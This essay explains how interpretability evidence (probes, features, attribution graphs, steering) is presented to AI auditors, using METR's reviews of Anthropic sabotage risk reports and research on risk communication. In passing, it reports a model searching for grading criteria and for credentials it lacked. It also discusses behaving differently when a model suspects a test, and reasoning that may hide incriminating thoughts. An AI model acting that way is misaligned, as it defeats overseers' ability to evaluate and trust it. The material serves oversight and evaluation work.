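# Presenting interpretability findings to human auditors and overseers

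## What reviewers are shown and what they have to decide

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model while it runs. Most of its results circulate among specialists, but some now reach reviewers, the auditors, overseers and officials who have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release or keep in use. Reviewers base that judgment partly on a write-up by a presenter, the person or team reporting the result. They see the result second-hand, as a diagram, a score, a list of labels or a paragraph of summary. A presenter may have spent weeks with the data, while a reviewer may have an afternoon and no access to the model.

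### What the evidence looks like on the page

A language model breaks text into small pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called an activation. Reviewers can't use the raw numbers, so presenters turn activations into something shorter.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal language or a bug in computer code. Presenters usually give each feature a short label and a panel showing the passages that activated it most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this layout in its system card (the document a laboratory publishes about a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. The transcript is on the left, with words highlighted where a feature was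 active, and the feature panels are on the right. In one figure, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" is active while the model searches a file system for the criteria that will be used to grade its work. A label summarises examples and can mislead. When Anthropic used features to flag training transcripts, it had to discard groups in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing a fictional character.

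Many features come from a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large dictionary. If *h* is the activation, the network finds strengths *f* and directions *d* such that

*h* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + error,

with nearly all the strengths at zero. Training penalises both a large error and a large amount of feature activity. The reviewer gets a ranked list of perhaps ten labels with a strength beside each. The error term is the part of the activation that no feature accounts for, and a list of labels leaves it out.

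A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a total above some threshold counts as a detection. Reviewers see one score per token or per transcript, or a chart of the probe's accuracy. Anthropic built a probe for Mythos Preview to detect whether the model represented its situation as a test. The researchers took the difference between the average activations on prompts that announced a test and on matched prompts that did not. They found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with another method of detecting the same thing, which a reviewer could not have guessed from the scores alone.

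An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The words of the prompt are at the bottom, the predicted word is at the top, and arrows connect the features in between. In an example that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and one path runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Even after software removes the weak links, a graph can hold hundreds of features. Presenters therefore group related features by hand and redraw the graph with a dozen boxes, so the simplified version depends on their judgement about which features belong together.

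Activation patching means replacing an activation with one from another run to see whether the output changes. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the answer depended on something in that activation. Researchers repeat the swap at every layer and position and show the results as a heat map, with darker cells where the swap moved the answer more.

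Steering is similar to patching. Researchers add or subtract varying amounts of a feature's direction and plot how often the model does something. These plots can be hard to read. For example, Anthropic studied an episode in which Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it lacked, and steered a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code". Turning the feature down made the search less common because the model approached the task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also made the search less common, but because the model refused more often. Anthropic plotted refusals as a second line on the same chart, and a reviewer needs that line to tell the two effects apart.

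Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, give reviewers sentences instead of charts. Each one is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from those words.

### Who reads it

A laboratory's own decision-makers have the fullest access, and they must decide by a deadline whether to release a model and with what safeguards. At Anthropic, this decision falls under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the precautions a model needs at given levels of capability. The company had committed to write a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. According to the *Sabotage Risk Report* on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, it did so to keep compliance from depending on difficult and subjective assessments of capability. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviews these reports and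 can see passages withheld from the public.

Outside evaluators instead judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. They work from whatever the developer agrees to share, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Developers still largely decide whether such reviews happen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

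Government officials must decide whether a developer has met its duties, whether to ask for more, and whether to restrict a model. Some have technical colleagues with their own access, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, which has tested Claude models. Others have only the published text, and often the most useful document for them is an outside evaluator's review. That review describes the developer's own account, and may reduce an interpretability result to half a sentence.

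### Understanding, checking and deciding

A good presentation can help a reviewer understand the claim, check it, or make a better decision, but success at one does not guarantee the others. Suppose a presenter reports that a feature for deception stayed inactive across 500 test conversations. One reviewer may understand the claim but be unable to check it without the conversations and the model. Another may have both and confirm the count, but still decide badly by treating it as proof that the feature will stay inactive in the millions of conversations to come. A third may reach the right decision from other evidence without reading the interpretability section.

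Reviewers can also agree with a presenter more often without making better decisions. Accepting a presenter's wrong conclusion is overreliance, and a clear, attractive page might increase agreement with wrong conclusions as well as right ones. Any test of whether a page improves decisions therefore has to include cases where the presenter is wrong.

Understanding is easy to mismeasure. The simplest method, asking readers how well they understood, measures self-rated understanding. Tested understanding is what readers can correctly predict, explain or detect, such as what the model would do if researchers suppressed a feature, or where the error is in a write-up that someone has deliberately altered. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people can overestimate how well they understand something. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices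 such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. Tested understanding is therefore better evidence of whether a presentation worked.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and published unusually full accounts of what it received and how it assessed the material. The sabotage reports concern the risk that a model, acting on its own, tampers with an organisation's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 and the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In both, it judged the risk to be "very low" but not negligible.

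According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, the Stress-Testing Team's draft review, sample data from its alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous capability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. It managed only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

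In one checklist answer, Anthropic had indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. A model under such pressure might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure was possibly not negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and acknowledged in it that internal miscommunications had become clear only through METR's questions (Anthropic, 2025). A better layout would not have exposed the error to a reader. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computation had gone into the models.

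Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, including five passages withheld from the public. It also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic held a general right to veto publication, which METR wants to limit to redactions in future.

METR scored the main claims on three scales. Adequacy of information is whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities that a little more information would settle. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is candid about its strength. Agreement is METR's own view of the claim, based on any evidence it has. The scales map loosely onto understanding, checking and deciding. METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, the original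 of 11 February and a revision of 3 March, and rated its four general claims as follows.

| Anthropic's claim | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Significant issues in February, sufficient in March | Mostly agree in February, agree in March |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
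| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Sufficient | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limits make ambitious harmful action very difficult | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agree |

METR found the information sufficient for all four claims in both versions, so Anthropic's explanations were mostly clear enough to follow. METR's concerns were about the arguments. It thought the model might recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, and it already knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its list, but it was as uncertain as before about hidden goals. METR (2026) still recommends that readers use the February review, because there METR assessed the report as it first received it.

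Some of METR's objections were about presentation. In the pilot, it could not tell how much weight each kind of evidence carried, and it suggested that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it had come out differently. In the Opus 4.6 report, it objected to a sentence about a staff survey. Anthropic wrote that none of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after a follow-up. METR rated the issue minor, though it worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Readers of Anthropic's sentence would probably rate it as clear, but they could not tell from it that five participants had first answered differently.

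A later METR review shows even more clearly that reviewers can agree with a conclusion while finding the developer's evidence for it inadequate. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed a section of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no", and it judged the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it agreed because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation supported the conclusion. How often reviewers endorse a developer's conclusions would therefore be a poor measure of how well the developer had supported them.

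Evidence about model internals played a small part in all this. In the pilot, Anthropic stated that it had not made significant use of interpretability or other tools based on internals. By Opus 4.6 it was using several. The system card describes experiments with attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The risk report cites interpretability among its sources for the claim that the assessment found no dangerous goals. It also cites several person-weeks of open-ended interpretability investigation to support the claim about hiding such goals. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught misaligned goals active across many contexts, but did not expect it to catch goals that surface only in situations the researchers had not studied. It also said that it did not understand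 its models' internal states well enough to reach a verdict from them alone.

In its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, METR lists no issues concerning this evidence. The omission is most noticeable on test awareness, METR's main worry, because Anthropic had run most of its important evaluations both with and without steering meant to suppress the model's sense of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that suppression modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, chiefly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. The tests may therefore make the model look better behaved than it is. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in real use. METR asked for deeper investigation of test awareness but did not discuss these experiments.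 It may have thought them too slight to matter or too hard to assess, but it gave no reason. Its reviews therefore contain no expert judgement on whether a particular interpretability finding was clear, checkable or useful.

### Why a dense page is hard to read

Most advice on presenting difficult material rests on the small capacity of working memory, the store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. The psychologist Nelson Cowan's widely used estimate is that it holds about four items at once. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, so a person who already knows a pattern can hold the whole pattern as one item, while a newcomer has to hold its parts separately.

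Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from the 1980s onwards, divides the demands on working memory by source. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and grows with the number of elements a reader has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. A presenter can reduce extraneous load without removing content, but reducing intrinsic load usually means leaving something out, spreading the material over several steps, or teaching the reader something beforehand.

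The Mythos Preview figures impose both intrinsic and extraneous cognitive load. To follow one, a reviewer must relate what the model did, which features were active at that moment, and what those features usually respond to. This load is intrinsic because the finding depends on all three. Matching a highlighted word on the left to the correct panel on the right adds extraneous load. The Opus 4.6 risk report arguably adds it too, because it gives interpretability a single paragraph while the key findings are in three sections of the system card, so the reviewer has to remember the claim while moving from one long document to another.

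Richard Mayer, an educational psychologist who studies how people learn from words and pictures, says readers use their mental capacity in three ways. They select some of the words and images to attend to, organise them into a structure such as a chain of causes, and integrate that structure with what they already know. A reviewer looking at an attribution graph has to pick out the path that matters from the side branches, see it as a sequence of steps that leads to the answer, and connect it to what else is known about the model, such as how it behaved in tests. A reviewer who stops before making that connection can redraw the graph from memory but still not know whether it should change the verdict.

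The usual presentation aids each target some part of this work. Signalling mainly helps selection, using cues such as headings, colour or dimming to direct attention without adding content. Segmentation divides material into meaningful parts that readers take at their own pace, so they can organise one part before moving to the next. Analogies help integration by tying a new structure to a familiar one. Mayer, Sweller and their colleagues developed these ideas largely in experiments on students learning unfamiliar material, and METR's staff are not in that position. An interpretability researcher may take in "Dallas, Texas, Austin" as one familiar pattern where an official sees a dozen boxes and arrows, so the same graph has a higher intrinsic load for the official. Help that benefits novices can do nothing for experts or even harm them, which psychologists call expertise reversal.

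## Stating what a finding shows and where it stops

Signalling, segmentation and analogies all assume that the presenter has a clear claim to convey. But a clear sentence can still mislead, as with Anthropic's sentence about its staff survey. A short sentence about a model's internals can likewise go well beyond what the experiment behind it showed.

### An invented example: a probe for flattery

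Suppose a presenter has trained a probe to detect flattery, meaning praise or agreement that the user's work does not deserve. The example and all its numbers are invented. The presenter runs the probe on 10,000 conversations that people have already read and labelled, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not flattering | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
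| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are right, or 27%.

In a second experiment, the presenter takes the direction defined by the probe's weights and removes the part of each activation that lies along it. On 100 test prompts that invite flattery, the model normally gives 40 flattering answers. It gives 22 with this direction removed, and 38 with a random direction removed instead.

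A careless presenter might write this up as follows:

> We have located the model's flattery mechanism. Our probe detects flattery with 90% sensitivity and 95% accuracy, and switching the mechanism off nearly halves flattery.

Every number here is correct. The probe catches 180 of 200 flattering conversations, it classifies 9,490 of 10,000 correctly, and a fall from 40 to 22 is a fall of 45%. But a probe that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because 9,800 of the 10,000 conversations contain no flattery. A reader could also easily mistake the 90% detection rate for the chance that a flag is right. Neither experiment can show that the presenter has located "the mechanism".

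### What a model represents and what it uses

The first experiment is an observation, and it shows that the activations contain information that correlates with flattery. A model could detect that a passage is flattering without this affecting what it writes. The second experiment is an intervention, and it tests whether changing the activations changes the answers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, make this distinction between studying features, the information a model's activations hold, and studying circuits, the pathways through which the model uses that information.

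*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. Claims of association, on the lowest rung, describe what goes together. Claims about interventions, on the middle rung, describe what happens on average when someone changes something. Counterfactual claims, on the top rung, describe what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

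Their worked example is refusal. If researchers can predict from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse, they can say refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say so for the conditions they tested. They still can't say the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), or that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. In the flattery example, 22 flattering answers remain after suppression, so either something else also produces flattery or the suppression was incomplete.

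Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot audit of 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording claims more than the evidence supports. They found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as saying more than the method supported. This figure is uncertain because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the initial annotations with human oversight, and when seven models repeated the exercise from fixed instructions, the results ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, and that the findings themselves may be sound.

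This happens easily with the verb "encodes". The paper's coding rules put it on the top rung, but its closing checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. If specialists can use the word both ways in one paper, an official who reads "the model encodes flattery" has little chance of knowing which is meant. "We can predict flattery from this layer" is longer but less ambiguous.

### The parts of a well-stated claim

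Two recent proposals list what authors should disclose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that authors should state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues also covers which alternatives remain open and where the result stops applying. Neither list includes error rates, which a reviewer needs for any detector.

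Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in ten prominent papers, though six discussed them in part. They also report no such section in a larger set of 30, but the coders for that set worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, even though it had a single coder and Lin and Liu did not choose the papers at random.

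A write-up should start with **one sentence that states the claim and its limits**. For the flattery probe, that sentence might be "The probe finds most of the flattery in these conversations, but most of its flags are wrong." The suppression result is a separate claim and should have its own sentence.

**The method** comes next: what the presenter did, on which model and data, and whether they observed the model or intervened on it. The important assumptions belong here too. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

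- The chosen components account for all the routes by which the effect travels.
- The swap does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant.
- The measure of behaviour captures the property of interest.

The flattery experiment relies on a version of the last assumption. That version would be false if suppression made the model curt and the people labelling its answers mistook curtness for honesty.

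**The comparison** shows the reviewer what the result would look like if the claim were false. For suppression, the comparison is a random direction, which is a fairly weak test because most random directions probably carry little that the model uses. Lin and Liu describe a case in which Makelov and colleagues patched what looked like the correct direction and got the expected change in behaviour, then got the same change from a direction at right angles to it. Suppressing a direction for enthusiasm or politeness would be a harder test of the flattery claim.

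A report should give the size of the effect as before-and-after figures, with the comparison beside them. Suppressing the probe's direction removed 18 flattering answers and suppressing the random one removed 2, a difference of 16 in 100. That difference is uncertain with so few prompts, and treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval from about 3 to 29. The summary "nearly halves flattery" leaves out both the comparison and the uncertainty.

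The error rates have to cover both misses and false alarms, and they need to come with the base rate, which is how common flattery is in the conversations. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the probe catches 90% of flattering conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2,000 of 10,000 conversations were flattering, it would raise 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, so 82% would be correct. If only 20 were flattering, it would raise 18 correct flags and about 500 wrong ones, so only 3% would be correct. A presenter who tests the probe on a set with plenty of flattery will therefore report a higher share of correct flags than auditors will see in ordinary use, if flattery is rarer there.

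**Rival explanations** are other ways to get the same result. The probe may respond to an enthusiastic tone, or to users who seek praise. Suppression may work by making the model refuse more often, as moderate steering did in Anthropic's experiment on Mythos Preview. The presenter should say which of these they have tested and which they haven't.

**What would overturn the claim** is close to what METR wanted when it asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence. For the claim that a probe detects flattery, this could be a test on warm answers that praise good work. If the probe flagged those as often as flattering answers, the presenter would have to withdraw the claim.

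### How far feature scores and attribution graphs reach

A feature's label describes the passages that activated it but doesn't show how many similar passages did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated each feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features that scored highly for interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor resemblance doesn't explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for real examples.

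Most clear-looking features did well on this test, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded features that were rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the original passages. The failures matter most when a presenter reports that something is absent. If a deception feature stays inactive, the reviewer also needs to know how often it responds to conversations that contain deception.

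Feature scores are a poor guide to what an intervention will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in which a model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer across prompts. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. They picked this example after seeing their results, but the pattern held more widely. Across four models, a simple probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17–35% of cases in which zeroing a feature had an effect.

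Those percentages look worse than coin-flipping partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe read only the last position in the text, and many features were active only at earlier positions. Predictions from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the activation, got the direction right in 91–97% of cases, but they became unreliable when the researchers steered very hard. To claim that a feature matters to an answer, a presenter should therefore intervene on that feature at the strength the claim is about.

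Attribution graphs depend on the analyst's choices, such as the threshold below which the software drops weak links, even though they look more like explanations than feature scores do. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graphs at nine settings and compared the results in pairs. On average, about a third of the links that appeared in either version of a graph appeared in both. In another analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the links survived all three. The nine settings were deliberately dissimilar, so two analysts following ordinary practice might agree more often. The tests also used small models and short factual prompts.

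A stable core of links still survived all nine settings. On average, these links carried more than 80% of the influence in the full graph, and patching the features they connected had a larger effect than patching random features. Parekh suggests reporting this core separately from links that appear only at some settings. The whole procedure adds little computing time, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for it.

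Graphs also vary between prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features behind probes for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs differed in places, but the features that best predicted the probe's result appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. One graph is therefore weak evidence of how a model generally behaves, and features that recur across many graphs are stronger evidence.

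The arrows in an attribution graph are predictions and can be wrong. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer kept in 74–89% of cases, but a standard graph is computed as if that set stayed the same. On one pair of layers, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. A corrected graph reduced the error to 0.121, but on the single task tested, it predicted the effect on the model's output less accurately than the standard graph. When a conclusion depends on one arrow, the presenter can zero the feature and rerun the model to measure the actual effect on that prompt.

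The table applies these limits to claims about flattery.

| Evidence | Wording it can support | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | We can predict flattery from this layer | The model knows it is flattering the user |
| Feature label | This feature tends to be active on flattering text | This is the model's concept of flattery |
| Attribution graph | On this prompt, these links remained at every threshold we tried | This is how the model decides to flatter |
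| Patching or suppression | Changing this activation reduced flattery on these prompts | This is the flattery mechanism |
| Steering | Adding this direction made flattery more common | The model uses this direction whenever it flatters |

With these limits in mind, the presenter of the invented finding could write:

> The probe found most of the flattery in these 10,000 conversations, but most of its flags were wrong. It flagged 670 conversations, of which 180 were flattering, and it missed another 20. Where flattery is rarer than 200 in 10,000, we expect a smaller share of its flags to be right. Suppressing the probe's direction reduced flattering answers from 40 to 22 on 100 prompts that invite flattery, while suppressing one random direction reduced them to 38. The direction seems to affect flattery on these prompts, but it may not be the only cause. We have not tested whether it affects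 enthusiasm in general. If suppressing it also reduced deserved praise, we would no longer say that it affects flattery in particular.

This is several times longer than the careless version, but a reviewer can act on it. The reviewer could use the probe to choose 670 conversations for people to read instead of 10,000, though they would miss 20 flattering ones. They would also know not to treat a single flag as proof.

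### Whether readers understand counts better than percentages

The better version reports "670 conversations, of which 180 were flattering" and leaves out the 90%. A good deal of research supports this choice. Psychologists call such figures natural frequencies: counts that come from following one group through a test, so that the base rate stays visible in the numbers. The alternative is conditional probabilities, such as a 90% chance of a flag if the conversation is flattering. Working out the chance that a flag is right then takes Bayes' rule:

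*P*(flattering | flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

With counts, the same calculation is 180 / (180 + 490).

Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems given as probabilities and about 24% solved them given as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Researchers disagree about why counts help. Some think human minds evolved to handle counts of events, and others think counts make it easier to see which groups are subsets of others. Either would be a reason to use counts, but 24% is still low. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who received counts turned them back into probabilities before calculating,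 which lost them the advantage.

Experts make these mistakes too. According to *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, a trial with medical students, both students and professionals often confuse the chance that a positive result is right with the test's sensitivity. For the flattery probe, that would mean thinking a positive result has a 90% chance of being right, when the chance is 27%. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists. Given conditional probabilities, 21% could work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. After training in converting the probabilities to natural frequencies, 87% could. Because they had training as well as a new format, the improvement can't be attributed to the format alone.

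The benefit may be smaller for experienced people. Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet (2015), in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, gave 259 students and 181 executives business problems, such as judging how likely it was that a defective part had come from a particular supplier. Counts raised the students' correct answers from 14.6% to 40.5%. The executives' correct answers rose from 26.6% to 36.2%, which could have been chance. Hoffrage and colleagues speculate that executives relied more on intuition from experience, but note that earlier studies of physicians and medical students had found no such difference. Fenwick and colleagues add that people with mathematical training can do well with probabilities, though part of their evidence is their own unpublished work.

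Some specialists prefer likelihood ratios, which divide how often a test is positive when the condition is present by how often it is positive when the condition is absent. The flattery probe flags 90% of flattering conversations and 5% of the others, so its ratio is 18. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a trial with 329 medical and psychology students, in which 36.2% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. There was no clear difference among the psychology students alone.

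Counts don't prevent every error. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, treatment cut the risk of losing several teeth by a quarter, from 4 patients in 100 to 3. Many dentists who saw the percentage thought treatment spared 25 in 100. Counts helped only slightly, and most dentists in both groups got it wrong because they ignored the starting risk. A reviewer who reads that suppression "cuts flattery by 45%" could likewise think it changed 45 answers in 100, when it changed 18 in 100, on prompts that invite flattery.

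None of these studies tested people who audit AI models. The nearest group is probably intelligence analysts, who also weigh uncertain evidence for someone else's decision. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* summarises an experiment by Mandel in which brief instruction with natural-frequency trees made analysts' probability estimates more coherent. Most of the experiments also set a harder task than a reviewer usually faces, because participants had to work out the answer themselves, whereas a presenter can print "180 of 670" for the reviewer. The format should matter more when reviewers have to redo the calculation for a different base rate, so it makes sense to give them the full table of counts as well.

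### Why a caveat belongs beside its result

Presenters often collect their caveats in a limitations section. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, tested whether this affects expert readers by randomly assigning 300 clinicians to read a medical abstract with or without a short limitations section. Average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Confidence was low in both groups, so the clinicians may have already allowed for such weaknesses. The added sentences were also fairly generic, mentioning limitations such as small samples and study quality.

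The wording of the result itself does seem to matter. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of misleading reporting, describes a randomised trial in which Boutron and colleagues gave cancer researchers abstracts with and without spin. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial, by 0.71 points on average, even though they rated the trial as less rigorous. The two trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, and neither tested moving the same caveat from the end of a page to beside the result. But together they suggest that a presenter should fix an overstated sentence before adding a warning elsewhere.

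Caveats also get lost when someone else retells a finding. *Claims of causality in health news* reports a trial in which researchers suggested changes to press releases, including statements about whether a study could show cause and effect. When a press release had such a statement, only 20% of news stories included one, and when it did not, almost none did. That comparison was not randomised, and the randomised comparison, 15% against 10%, was inconclusive. An official who learns of an interpretability result from half a sentence in an outside evaluator's review is in much the same position as a newspaper reader.

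The safest caveat is therefore one that nobody can drop without rewriting the result. "The probe has 90% sensitivity" needs a separate warning about false alarms, which can get left out, while "Of its 670 flags, 180 were right" includes the false alarms in the result itself. Not every limitation can be built in this way, and a result with six qualifications would be unreadable. Limitations that could change the reviewer's decision, such as the base rate for the flattery probe, should come first, and routine ones can wait until the end.

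## Dividing dense evidence into parts

A presenter can describe one finding about one probe in a paragraph, but an attribution graph may have hundreds of features and a system card may contain dozens of findings, so the presenter has to decide where to divide them. Segmentation should help because a reader who has understood one part can remember it as a single item while reading the next. This reduces the number of separate elements the reader has to keep in mind at once, without removing any material.

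### What segmentation does for students

In 2001, Mayer and Chandler showed students a 140-second narrated animation about lightning. Some watched it without a break, while others watched it in 16 pieces, each with about one sentence of narration, and clicked a button to continue. The second group scored more than one standard deviation higher on a transfer test, which asks people to apply what they have learned to new questions.

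*Applying the segmenting principle to online geography slideshow lessons* (Mayer, Howarth and colleagues, 2017) summarises a 2014 review by Mayer and Pilegard, in which segmentation improved transfer scores in 10 of 10 published comparisons. The median effect was *d* = 0.79, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores. With an effect that large, the average student in the segmented group would outscore nearly four in five students in the unsegmented group.

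A 2019 meta-analysis by Rey and colleagues found less than half of that. It covered 56 studies, with 88 comparisons and 7,713 participants. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons* reports the results but misprints the retention figure as .032, which is outside the interval given for it.

| Outcome | Number of effects | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better retention | 67 | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.43 |
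| Better transfer | 56 | 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| Lower cognitive load | 20 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.39 |
| Longer learning time | 19 | 0.92 | 0.20 to 1.64 |

With an effect size of 0.36, the average student in the segmented group would outscore about 64% of students in the unsegmented group. The two estimates differ at least partly because they cover different studies. Mayer and Pilegard took the median of ten published comparisons, mostly of narrated animations, and Mayer was an author of some of those experiments. Rey and colleagues pooled a much wider set, including lessons in which the software set the pace. Small collections of published results also tend to overstate effects, because striking results are easier to publish, but it isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

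The lower estimate is the better guide for a written report. Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues treat segmentation mainly as a remedy for transient information, such as animation and video, that disappears before the learner has processed it. A page stays in view, and its readers already set their own pace. Mayer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Stiller and colleagues in which segmentation helped much less when the words were printed than when they were narrated.

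Mayer and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a report. They gave 196 college students a 12-slide lesson on mapping software. All the students controlled when to move to the next slide, but some saw each slide appear one step at a time. Those students did better on the transfer test (*d* = 0.34). Mayer and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, in geoscience and chemistry, in which breaking a complex data graph into parts improved performance. Attribution graphs are similar to those data graphs, though the people in the two studies were not auditing anything.

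In the meta-analysis, the largest effect of segmentation is that learners take more time. The extra time may be part of how segmentation works. *The effects of segmentation on cognitive load, vocabulary learning and retention* suggests that learners use the pauses to connect new material with what came before. A reviewer with one afternoon may click straight through the pauses and get little from them. Researchers have not established how long each part should be. None of these studies tested people who audit AI, although Rey and colleagues found a larger gain in retention among learners with more prior knowledge.

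### What a new name costs the reader

Dividing material usually means naming the parts, and names place a burden on the reader. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured this burden by asking people to work with rules that a machine had supposedly used to recommend meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would make a recommendation right or wrong.

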